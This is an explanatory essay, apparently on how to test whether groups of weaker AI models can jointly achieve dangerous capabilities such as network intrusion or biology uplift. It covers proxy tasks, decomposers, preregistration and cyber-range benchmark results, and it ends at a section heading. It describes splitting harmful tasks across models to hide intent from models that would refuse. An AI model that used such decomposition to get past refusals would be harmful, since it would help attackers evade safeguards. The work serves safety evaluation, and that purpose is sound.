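# How to test whether dangerous AI capabilities can be assembled from weaker models

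## Why it matters whether dangerous capabilities can be split among weaker models

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to cause serious harm or to substantially help a person cause it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives cyber offence, manipulation and bioterrorism as examples of what developers test for before they release a model. Work on chemical weapons is also a dangerous capability, and so is automated AI research, because a system that does AI research can help build systems with all the other abilities. Developers mostly test one model at a time, but a group of models, connected by ordinary software that passes messages and files among them, may be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. For example, ten weaker models might together complete a long simulated network intrusion that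 no available model can complete alone.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a recent case. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a controlled, simulated network that mimics real systems. Three OpenAI models tried to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems without human help, and the testers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

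Some of the test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team responded to the attack, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI pointed out that better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore failed in one particular setup, and the test doesn't show how ten copies of it would have done if they had divided the work.

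### Models, agents and composite systems

Here, a model means a large language model, a program trained to take in text and produce text. A model can only produce text on its own, so to make it act, developers surround it with a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and control software. A model running inside a scaffold towards some goal is an agent. On a cyber range, the model reads what the network has returned and writes a command, then the scaffold runs the command and returns the result to the model for the next round. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), according to Help Net Security.

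A composite system is several model instances, with their tools and connecting software, working on one task. Each instance is a component, and the components may be copies of one model or different models. A "weaker" component is one that scores lower when tested alone, whatever its size or price. The decomposer, which splits the task into subtasks, can be a person, a fixed program, a strong model or the weak models themselves. The choice of decomposer affects how to interpret a result, because if a brilliant person divides a task into easy subtasks for mediocre models, their success may be due more to the person's ability than to their own.

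A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The 15.4 hours above are machine running time, so they are not a time horizon. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) puts the horizon of most models on software tasks at under three hours, though the strongest models have since passed that figure. Components that manage one-hour tasks could together complete a task that takes a person forty hours if the task can be divided into forty one-hour pieces and someone can work out how to divide it. Most of the dispute is about whether real tasks can be divided this way.

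### Why weaker models might be enough

Groups of people routinely do what no member could do alone. No single employee of an aircraft maker, for example, could build an airliner. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare groups of AI agents to companies and to research institutes, which work on interdisciplinary problems too broad for any one polymath. They add that AI groups should coordinate better than human ones. Agents can exchange information very quickly, they can be copies of a single model and so less likely to pursue conflicting goals, and one coordinator can in principle direct every member without layers of management.

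The analogy with a company is good but incomplete. A company's members are already general intelligences, and each can notice when an instruction makes no sense and ask about it. It is much less obvious that a hundred people who cannot do physics could together do the work of a physicist.

Paul Christiano's amplification proposal describes the mechanism more precisely. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out a method for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge. A human expert H takes a hard question, picks out useful subquestions, gives each to a copy of a model X, and assembles an answer from the replies. H and the copies of X together form a composite, Amplify^H(X). X then learns to produce the composite's answers by itself, H coordinates copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats. At every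 stage the composite should be a little more capable than one copy of X, and training brings X closer to the composite's level.

They tried this on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. It worked: X learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, though at about twice the computation per question. But a hand-coded algorithm took the place of the human and did all the splitting. The authors say plainly that the experiments shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They also state as an assumption that several agents can solve problems more effectively together than one agent can. So the result is an existence proof for tasks with a known decomposition, which is worth having, and it says little about network intrusions. (Researchers have also tried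 the idea on groups of people who each saw only part of a problem.)

K. Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", in which general intelligence belongs to a whole system of AI services, including the service of developing new services. Agents are one class of product within that system, which does not need a single all-purpose agent to drive it. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role in this name as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He also holds that high-level design work breaks into distinct subtasks that need no agent.

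However, Drexler's model supports the case for decomposition less than it first seems to, because his services can be superhuman at their own jobs. Someone who has only weak models would have to divide a dangerous project among models that are mediocre at everything, which may not work even if dividing it among superhuman specialists would.

Tomašev and colleagues' "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills, which pass each task to whichever agent does it best. Part of their argument is that a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper, narrower agents, which can then find and hire one another through standard protocols. The transition could be gradual, or it could be sudden if somebody introduces a better coordinating program.

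Their worked example is a financial report. One agent delegates, a second searches for news and filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to find trends, and the first writes the summary. They conclude that the group has a capability that no member has. That is true as they describe it, but the members differ mainly in their tools. One competent agent with the search engine, the document parser and the code interpreter might well write the report alone. An example like this doesn't show whether grouping agents makes up for a lack of ability or only for a lack of tools, and an experiment has to separate the two.

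### Why one strong model might be necessary

Some problems seem solvable only when one person or model knows all the relevant facts. Someone who knows an odd detail about each of two machines may see that the details can be combined to gain access. Two people who know one detail each may never mention them, because neither looks important alone. Christiano and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole. The Astra runs fit this description. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and "combined what they learned across systems". This shows how single strong models succeeded, but it does not prove that a group with good shared notes would have failed.

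Errors also accumulate over long tasks. AISI notes that even its expert-level security puzzles test specific skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. For 32 steps, that is about 3% when p is 0.9 and about 73% when p is 0.99. To finish half the time, a system needs roughly 98% reliability at every step. Splitting the steps among ten components doesn't reduce the number of steps, and each handover adds another chance of error.

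A chain is much more likely to succeed if the components can check their work and retry. Let p be 0.9 again, but allow up to three tries at each step, with a perfect test of whether a try worked. Each step now succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole chain about 97% of the time. Even components that fail half their tries would finish more than a third of the chains if they had five tries per step. So compounding error is a weaker objection than people often take it to be, provided that the checks are good and the failures are independent. Neither condition is safe to assume. Copies of one model tend to share weaknesses, so the tenth copy may get stuck where the first one did. A failed step in an intrusion may also alert the defenders, which rules out a second try.

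AISI ran seven models on a simulated corporate network attack of 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and the best single run completed 22. AISI later reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Stronger models get further, but AISI also found gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which took no special skill from the operator. Weaker models can therefore do more than the 10-million-token runs showed. It also means that if a team of ten models beats a single model given a tenth of the team's budget, the team may have won only because it used more tokens.

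The objection I would expect to last longest (in the sense that cheaper computing does least to answer it) concerns plans rather than steps.

 

A program can often check whether a command worked, but it is much harder to judge halfway through an attack whether the attacker is working on the right part of the network. A weak planner can direct reliable executors through twenty successful steps and still reach a dead end. Christiano and colleagues list managing the security of a large computer network, along with economic policy and scientific research, among the tasks that one person cannot perform or judge. The results may eventually show whether the decisions were good, but that feedback comes too slowly to guide them.

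Both sides can accept most of this. Optimists about decomposition assume that the task can be divided well and the pieces checked reliably, while sceptics doubt that weak models can do either. If that is the main disagreement, whether a capability can be split among weaker models probably depends on the capability. Mass persuasion divides easily because it already consists of many separate conversations, although how persuasive each one is still depends on the model holding it. Intrusion is a series of steps, some of which can be checked well. Original research looks like the hardest case for a group of weak models, since both the plan and the insight are difficult to verify early.

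### Lack of ability and concealment of intent

People split work among models either because no single model can do the whole job or because a capable model would refuse the job if it saw all of it. Discussions often confuse these two reasons. Jones and colleagues found that combinations of models can produce harmful outputs far more often than any of the models alone, even when each model is safe by itself. In their main cases, the stronger model could do the harmful task but would refuse it, while the weaker model would comply but lacked the skill.

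The question about the ten weaker models is about ability rather than concealment of intent. The test that separates these is whether one model could do the task alone if no model refused any request. If it could, splitting the task served to hide intent. If only a group could do it, the group has added ability. AISI switched off the safeguards on Zero Energy, so its results are evidence about ability in this sense. The remedies also differ, because better detection of disguised requests helps against concealment but does nothing about a group of freely downloadable models that never refuse.

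### What depends on the answer

Splitting a dangerous capability among weaker models could let more people carry out attacks. If an intrusion like the one on Zero Energy needs a single very strong model, the plausible attackers are those who can use such a model with its safeguards off, and its developer can monitor and restrict access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove that control. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that open-weight releases trail the frontier by four to six months, and that open models will likely reach Astra's level in cyber offence during 2027. Defenders can use that delay to repair their systems, but the estimate compares single models. If ten weaker open models could together do what Astra does alone, the delay would be shorter than estimated, and might already be over.

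This also matters for testing, because a developer who shows that a model fails at a dangerous task has shown this only for that model in that scaffold. If groups add a lot of ability, the developer must also test groups, including ones with other companies' models, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the resulting gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone. This is sensible, but it requires a serious attempt to find the best each member can do alone.

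The answer also affects where governments should put limits. Some laws impose requirements on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which makes most sense if the danger comes from individual strong models. If weak models can be combined to do dangerous things, governments might instead consider limits on large-scale use of computing or on the software that coordinates agents. Rules aimed only at the strongest models would miss dangerous combinations of weaker ones, while rules for every small model would burden many harmless users if the combinations turn out not to work.

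Dividing a task among models may lower the capability each one needs without removing the need for it. For example, ten copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed on a range where ten thousand copies of a much older model would make no progress. Experiments can measure how far division of labour lowers the requirement, for which tasks and at what cost.

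## Stating the hypothesis so that a result can count for or against it

People on both sides of the dispute ask whether a dangerous capability "decomposes", meaning that weaker models can complete the work by dividing it up. Nobody can test the question in that form, because each side can explain away a result it doesn't like. A sceptic can object that ten weak models succeeded because a person had told them where to look, and an optimist can answer a failure by saying that the work needed twenty models, better notes or another week.

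*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare two seemingly contradictory claims. One is that a single agent does at least as well as any network of agents with the same information and budget. The other is that dividing the work works better, with an advantage that grows on longer tasks. In the model, the first claim holds for agents that can use everything in their context (the text they have in view) without loss, while the second holds for agents whose work gets worse as their context fills up, once the losses they could avoid by delegating outweigh the drawbacks of a handover.

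### A claim that can fail

Suppose a programmer takes a billing program of 2,000 files and plants one fault in it, which makes some refunds a cent too small. The task is to find the fault and repair it. A testable claim about this task has the following form:

> Some composite of components no stronger than s, within budget B and channel C, succeeds on task T with probability at least p.

T should be a population of tasks, such as 100 billing programs, each with one fault that the experimenters chose by a fixed rule, because a team may succeed at a single task by luck. p is the success rate that would matter, say 50%. The limit s applies to each component tested alone, for instance at most 5 repairs out of the 100. It must be well below p, or a single component could do the job and the claim would be true without any division of labour. B is the total for the whole team, including tokens,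 attempts, running time and any hours of human help. C sets what the components can exchange, such as 200-word messages in a shared log. If every component can read everything the others have read, a success is only weak evidence that the task can be done when it is divided.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, similarly define an agent system as a set of agents, a shared environment, a pattern of who can send messages to whom, and a policy that directs the work. They kept tools, prompts and compute the same across 260 configurations, so that differences in score would come from model strength and how the agents were organised.

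The claim is that some composite works, so one working composite proves it, but no single failure refutes it, since a different composite might have worked. Experimenters therefore have to name in advance which composites they will build and how much effort they will put into each. A failure then counts against those composites, and less strongly against others like them.

### Who splits the task

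The decomposer D is a sixth variable, and the claim changes a great deal with it. In symbols, the full statement is

∃ K ∈ 𝒦(s, B, C, D) : Pr(K succeeds on T) ≥ p,

where 𝒦 is the set of composites that keep to the limits and use decomposer D. If D is itself a strong model, the statement has to exempt it from s openly.

The evidence so far suggests that a weak decomposer is sometimes good enough. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, tried all nine pairings of a small, a medium and a larger model as decomposer and executor on mathematics problems, and found that the executor's size mattered more than the decomposer's. *StructRL* (2026) trains robots on household tasks that a language model has split into stages. When a small open model replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the decomposer, the robots' success rate fell only from 49.1% to 45.7%. But most people could say roughly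 how to split a mathematics problem or a household chore, whereas much of the work in the billing fault task is finding out where to look. So it makes sense to run the same tasks with four decomposers, in order of how much they help the weak models, starting with the most helpful.

In the weakest version of the hypothesis, a person supplies the subtasks. Someone who knows billing software might write "list every function that rounds an amount" and "check what each one does with a negative number". Success shows that the component models can do these subtasks, but not that anyone could have found the subtasks without already understanding the fault. Jones and colleagues point out more generally that if whoever directs the models could produce the harmful result unaided, success with the models shows nothing. In the billing experiment, the person should therefore write the subtasks before anyone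 plants the fault.

The most impressive result at this level comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, in over a million moves without a mistake. Small models were enough, with each call handling one move. The system sampled answers for each move until one led every other by a set number of votes. For this to work, each step has to be small enough that the right answer is likely and no wrong answer is likelier. But the experimenters took the steps as given, and they describe finding good decompositions automatically as an open question.

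Fixed software can also do the splitting, as in Christiano and colleagues' hand-coded algorithm. For the billing program, it might send each file to a component, ask whether anything looks wrong, and collect the replies. This particular design would miss a fault that is visible only when two files are compared. Success with fixed software proves more, because anyone who has the software can reuse the skill that went into writing it. It would still leave open whether the software works on other kinds of task and how much of the job the software does itself.

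A strong model can also be the decomposer. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), GPT-5 writes code that splits a very long text and sends pieces to the weaker GPT-5-mini. In the billing case, a strong model would read the complaint about refunds and an outline of the program, then assign checks to weak models. Success would show that weak models can do most of the work, which could make the project cheaper, but an attacker would still need access to a strong model. Success would also leave open whether the strong model could have repaired the fault alone, which the experimenters can test by giving it the whole budget.

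At the top, the weak models split the task themselves. *EffGen* (2026) describes a system in which one small model divides a question into subtasks, works out which depend on which, and answers them. If a team like this repaired the billing programs, it would have done so without any help from a stronger model during the run. This result should worry people most. But people designed *EffGen*'s four ways of splitting a task and wrote the prompts for them, so the scaffold still contains some human skill. The result may also not carry over to other models. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that letting a model call itself on pieces of a long text helped the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B but in most cases hurt GPT-5.

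If a team of weaker models succeeds when a person divides the task into subtasks but fails when it has to divide the task itself, the models can do the subtasks and the difficulty is in dividing the task. Without easier conditions like the first, the experimenters would know only that the team had failed.

### Where strength hides

The limit s covers the models, but the ability may come from another part of the composite. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) gives a clear example, using a program that turns written requests into edits of a 3D scene. When models had to compose the whole command, a small model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 27% on 88 test requests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 89%. Gowda then moved the parts with a definite answer into ordinary software, which worked out what object the user meant and, usually, what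 operation to apply. The small model's score rose to 85%, compared with 90% for Claude Fable 5.1 in the same setup.

The tiny model had not changed. All nine models in the test got the same score for choosing the operation, because the software chose it in 31 of 32 cases. The models still had to name unlabelled parts themselves, and their scores on that task ranged from 67% to 100%, though it had only nine items. This is one system by one author, but it suggests a useful check. If experimenters replace the components with much weaker ones and success barely falls, the software probably accounts for most of the success. The result could still matter if the software is simple and general, because an attacker could write it too. It is much weaker evidence about what weak models can do if the software took an expert months to write and works only on these tasks.

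Similarly, *SCOPE* (2026) found that accuracy depended much less on which model answered once written policies were turned into small yes-or-no questions. Its rewriting procedure tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best. An attacker could not copy that step without a way to score the versions.

Hints in prompts are easy to overlook. A prompt that mentions rounding and refunds gives away much of the billing fault, so someone who hasn't seen the test programs should write the prompts. Who decided where to look is also at issue in the dispute over whether small models matched Claude Mythos Preview at finding bugs.

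Specialised tools can be just as helpful. On a test about pairs of entries in a long document, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100 and Zhang and colleagues' full system scored 58. But GPT-5 scored 43.9 with the coding environment and no calls to weaker models, so most of the gain came from the coding environment.

A strong model may also review the answers at the end. If weak models check 2,000 files and raise a false alarm on 5% of them, they produce about 100 false reports, and picking out the real fault may then be the hardest part of the task. The simplest rule is that every model that runs during the task, including the reviewer, is a component and falls under s, except a decomposer that the claim explicitly exempts.

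Components with internet access may find an existing answer, such as an old repair of the same fault. Experimenters can plant new faults, cut off outside access and search the logs for copied solutions.

Lastly, a small model may have learned from a strong one, which is called distillation. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 recorded runs of a model sixty times its size. The training improved its scores by a median of 28% and brought it close to GPT-5 used on its own on three long-text tasks, where the untrained version struggled. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so they would count as equally weak under a limit on size.

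Experimenters therefore have to measure strength by testing each component alone on the whole task, with the same budget, tools and prompts as the team. They should also test it on a sample of the subtasks, since distillation can make a model excellent at one subtask and leave its score on the whole task low. Jones and colleagues added another good comparison, in which a single model works through the decomposed task by itself. This separates the effect of splitting the task from the effect of combining models. Kim and colleagues rank their models by an index of general test scores, which is better than ranking by size, but a general index doesn't measure how well a model finds billing faults.

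### Three findings that people confuse

A composite may beat its own components, match a stronger model, or reach the level at which the capability becomes dangerous, and none of these results implies the others.

Kim and colleagues mostly measured whether teams beat a single agent that used the same model. Average success rose from 35% to 63% on financial analysis when a coordinator directed the team, but fell from 57% to 17% on a planning game when the agents worked independently. Even the large gain on financial analysis doesn't show that a team of weak models equals one strong model.

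To show that, experimenters need a baseline in which a single strong model has its own tools. Meyerson and colleagues present their million-move run as something a single agent could not do, which is fair if the agent has to write out every move. But they also accept that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, so a strong model that can run code would presumably have little trouble with it.

The danger level is a fixed success rate, so comparing a composite with other systems doesn't show whether it has reached that level. Suppose the level is 50%. A composite that scores 8% when its components score 2% is still far below it. A composite that scores 60% has passed it, even if the strong model scores 95%. If the strong model scores only 10%, a composite that matches it is also far below the level. The formal claim above concerns the third finding, that a composite reaches the danger level, so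 p should come from an analysis of the threat and not from another model's score.

### Registering the claim in advance

Experimenters can make many small choices after seeing results, and AI agents make it easy to rerun an experiment with different ones. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to sway an estimate. The models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on the model, the wording and other reasonable choices. An experiment on composites involves even more choices, such as the number of components and the rules for messages.

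Pre-registration means committing publicly to the hypothesis, methods and analysis before collecting data. Horton and colleagues object that this achieves little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying until something works, and that seems right here. Experimenters can legitimately search for a composite that works, because the hypothesis is that at least one does. But they should search using practice tasks, then test the best composite on new ones. Vaccaro's template allows such stages if the experimenters first write down the rule for moving between them. It also includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot.

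*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) took the stricter approach of registering its protocol on March 25, 2026 and then running it on models released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the protocol to those models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting evaluations, covers whether a test's developers registered its scope, intended claims and task-selection rules before building it.

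*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks developers who test for chemical and biological capabilities to report what evidence would have overturned their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand. Registration with a credible third party is acceptable, which suits tasks too sensitive to publish.

The form below is filled in for the billing example. If the team's true success rate were exactly 50%, about 3.5% of experiments with 100 programs would produce 61 or more successes, or 39 or fewer, by chance. A result from 40 to 60 doesn't show clearly whether the true rate is above or below 50%.

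| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task (T) | Repair one newly planted fault in each of 100 unseen billing programs; hidden tests judge the repair |
| Component strength (s) | Alone, with the team's full budget, tools and prompts, no component repairs more than 5 of the 100 |
| Budget (B) | 20 million tokens and one submitted repair per program; no human help during the run |
| Channel (C) | Messages of up to 200 words in one shared log |
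| Success rate (p) | 50% |
| Decomposer (D) | The weak components themselves |
| Composites | Three named designs; the best on 30 practice programs goes on to the 100 |
| Fixed materials | Exact model versions, full prompts, software and retry rules, with a history of the pilot |
| Hidden strength | Authors of the prompts and tools; training history of each model; a rerun with much weaker components; a search of the logs for copied repairs |
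| Reported separately | Scores of the best component alone and of the single strong baseline |
| Confirms the claim | 61 or more repairs, with every component within s |
| Counts as a refutation | 39 or fewer repairs, for the registered designs at this budget and channel |
| Leaves the claim open | 40 to 60 repairs; or, whatever the score, a component above s, a leaked solution, or technical failures in more than 10 runs |

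## Choosing safe proxy tasks

The billing task in the form above stands in for a dangerous one. Experimenters cannot break into a hospital's network or make a dangerous virus to find out whether ten weak models could manage it. Even if they could do this safely, a full account of a success would help others repeat it. So they use a proxy task, a safe task that makes the same demands as the dangerous one.

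Changes that make a task safe often make it easier to split into parts. For example, an intrusion may depend on connecting odd details from two machines. A tester who turns it into separate puzzles, one for each machine, makes the task safe, cheap to run and easy to mark, but removes the need to connect those details. If ten weak models solved every puzzle, the tester still wouldn't know whether they could have made the connection.

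### What a good proxy needs

A proxy task should roughly match the dangerous task in how much its steps depend on each other, how much global context and tacit skill it requires, and what feedback it gives. People who do the lawful version of the work, such as security testers and virologists, can rate the dangerous task on these points without describing how to do it. The results will be hard to interpret unless the proxy's length can be adjusted, its scores have room to rise, and its solutions are unpublished.

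Steps depend on each other when a later one needs something that only an earlier one provides. A simple check is to give a fresh model a late step without any of the earlier results. If it does about as well as a model that has them, the task is a set of small independent tasks, and a team will score well on it just by working in parallel.

Global context is harder to test for. The billing fault needs it if the fault is visible only when somebody compares two distant files. Experimenters can show a strong model the whole program, then show it one file at a time and let it keep only brief notes. If its repair rate falls sharply, that suggests the task needs global context. The test requires a strong model because a weak one may fail in both conditions.

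Tacit skill is know-how that people pick up through practice, such as seeing at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy. Experimenters can roughly measure it by giving specialists and capable newcomers the same written procedure and comparing their success rates. Researchers disagree about how much tacit skill a biology proxy should demand. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. A proxy can accidentally leave tacit skill out if its data are too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks built on raw experimental data, because charts and images picked for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

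Every proxy needs a verifier to score it, but the team should see the verifier's verdicts only if an attacker would get similar feedback. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. All three attempts in a real laboratory worked, a higher success rate than in simulation, probably because the model received error messages in the laboratory version and corrected the program until it ran. A proxy with too little feedback can therefore understate what a system can do.

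Verifiers also need checking, which experimenters can do by submitting answers they already know to be right or wrong and counting the verifier's mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests models' plans for assembling DNA, uses a simulator that reports only the first error that stops a plan. Experimenters therefore can't tell whether the later steps would have worked, which is a drawback if they want to know which steps of a long task fail.

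The length of a proxy task has to be adjustable because the argument that a strong model is needed is mostly about long tasks. Experimenters should time skilled people on each version to confirm that those designed to be longer take more time. Adding 2,000 irrelevant files to a billing program, for example, makes the program bigger but may not add any steps to the repair.

A pilot run shows whether a task can reveal differences between systems. If one weak component already repairs 90% of the programs, combining it with others can hardly raise the score, and if even the single strong baseline repairs none, every system will look the same. In some fields, human expert scores are no longer a useful upper benchmark. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22%,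 while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. SecureBio also reports that an unreleased model outscored every expert. Models can still improve on this test, but beating the experts no longer distinguishes one strong model from another.

The answers should also not appear in the models' training data. Experimenters can search the web for distinctive phrases from the tasks and compare scores on old tasks with scores on new variants. Public tests often leak. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) stopped collecting data early on one public benchmark because a few participants had found its questions online.

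### When hints and milestones do the splitting

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from private laboratory records to avoid using published answers. An agent sees the records that existed at some point in a real project and has to decide what to do next. Each task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided, and the agent's score is the share it meets. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 40.8%, and no agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

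They then took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed to evidence that GPT-6 Astra already had, without giving the answer, and GPT-6 Astra got all five right. In a drug study, the hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a correlate, and the score rose from 20% to 75%. These were single runs, published by a company that offers to make such tasks for clients, so the exact size of the gains deserves little weight. But if one sentence can help one of the strongest models this much, the hints in a benchmark could easily account for a team's success.

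Benchmark designers often divide a long task into milestones so that partial progress counts. If the models can see a list such as "find the function that rounds" and "test it on a negative amount", a person has already broken the task down for them. Milestones that only the scorer can see avoid this problem and show where a team of models stopped. However, if the software restarts a failed attempt from the last milestone, it removes errors that would have ruined a real attempt.

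Background documents can also be hints. On one virology design task, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave participants the paper that described the underlying method, and they acknowledge that this made the task closer to interpreting a paper than to searching the literature. Evaluators can check for this by running the same tasks with and without the hints, visible milestones and documents, and reporting both scores.

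### Cyber offence

Cyber offence has the best supply of proxies, since the real activity also happens on computers. They include The Last Ones (AISI's 32-step corporate network range), MHBench (networks of several machines) and ExploitBench (software flaws). Many other tasks cover one flaw on one machine. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically joins such tasks into longer attacks.

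RangeBench is built from 257 small environments, each containing a publicly disclosed flaw. AI agents attack each one and record what access the attack needs and what access it gives, such as the ability to read files or run commands. They succeeded on 239. Another program then places three flaws in a simulated company network with three layers, so that the access gained in one layer is enough to start on the next. It examined 23,789 combinations and rejected 92% as incompatible. An agent with instructions for each separate attack then tries to carry out the whole sequence, and the network enters the benchmark only if the agent succeeds. The benchmark has 1,148 networks, made up of 287 distinct attack chains in networks of four sizes.

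Matching access makes the steps depend on each other. When Jiang and colleagues combined flaws at random, the agent could complete only 4% of the attacks, compared with 60% when they used everything the system had recorded.

They ran each of four models once on each range at each level of information. The first two columns of results below come from runs in which the model was given the network's layout, the services and known flaw on each target, and any passwords it needed.

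| Model | Reached first target, full details | Reached all three, full details | Reached all three, layout only | Reached all three, entry address and goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 20.1% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 14.9% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 6.6% | 4.5% |

Success fell with depth for every model. Of the runs that reached the first target, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to finish the chain. Kimi-K3 reached the second target in 64.2% of its runs, so about 13% of the remaining runs failed at each of the second and third targets. Compounding error alone would produce this pattern, even if keeping a long attack in mind added no difficulty. But the later flaws may be harder or easier than the first, so these data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Jiang and colleagues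 note that separating the two would require runs that start partway through the chain, from a standard foothold.

Giving the models full details about the targets roughly tripled their success compared with giving them only the layout. Some of this gain may be recall, since the flaws are public and the models may have read about them. The details also include where to go and what to try there, which is much of what a planner has to work out. The depth measurements all come from this condition, which gave the models the most information, so they reflect the models' ability to carry out a plan more than their ability to make one.

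Network size mattered less. Increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 mostly made the agents search longer. They made 51% to 74% more tool calls, and their success rate fell by roughly 10 percentage points.

By the criteria above, RangeBench has real dependence between steps, a good verifier and plenty of room for scores to rise. It is weaker on training data, and its chains have only three steps, always in a straight line. The main problem is that every range has a known decomposition, because the system assembled it from attacks that agents had already carried out separately. A team of weak models that did well on RangeBench would show that it can handle attacks made of separable pieces, but a real network may require an attack that can't be assembled that way.

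### Biology

In biology, most proxy tasks are written or computer-based, and results on them can be poor predictors of laboratory performance. On such tasks, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent test in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure, as did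 five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

The trial gives strong reason not to infer laboratory success from written answers, but it doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the group with models reached the step than of the group without them. The pooled estimate is that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

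*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examined the participants' notebooks and traced part of the gap to a purely computational problem, choosing the right DNA pieces from a set of 17, rather than to tacit skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today might come out differently. The correction also shows that a loosely defined milestone can lead researchers to attribute a failure to the wrong step.

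For safety, Hong and colleagues made the trial's tasks biologically unconnected, so the product of one was of no use in the next. Participants never had to carry their own materials and mistakes through the whole process. Separating the tasks was surely right, but it removed much of the dependence between steps that an experiment on decomposition needs. An experimenter could restore that dependence with a harmless procedure in which each step uses the product of the one before.

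### AI research and persuasion

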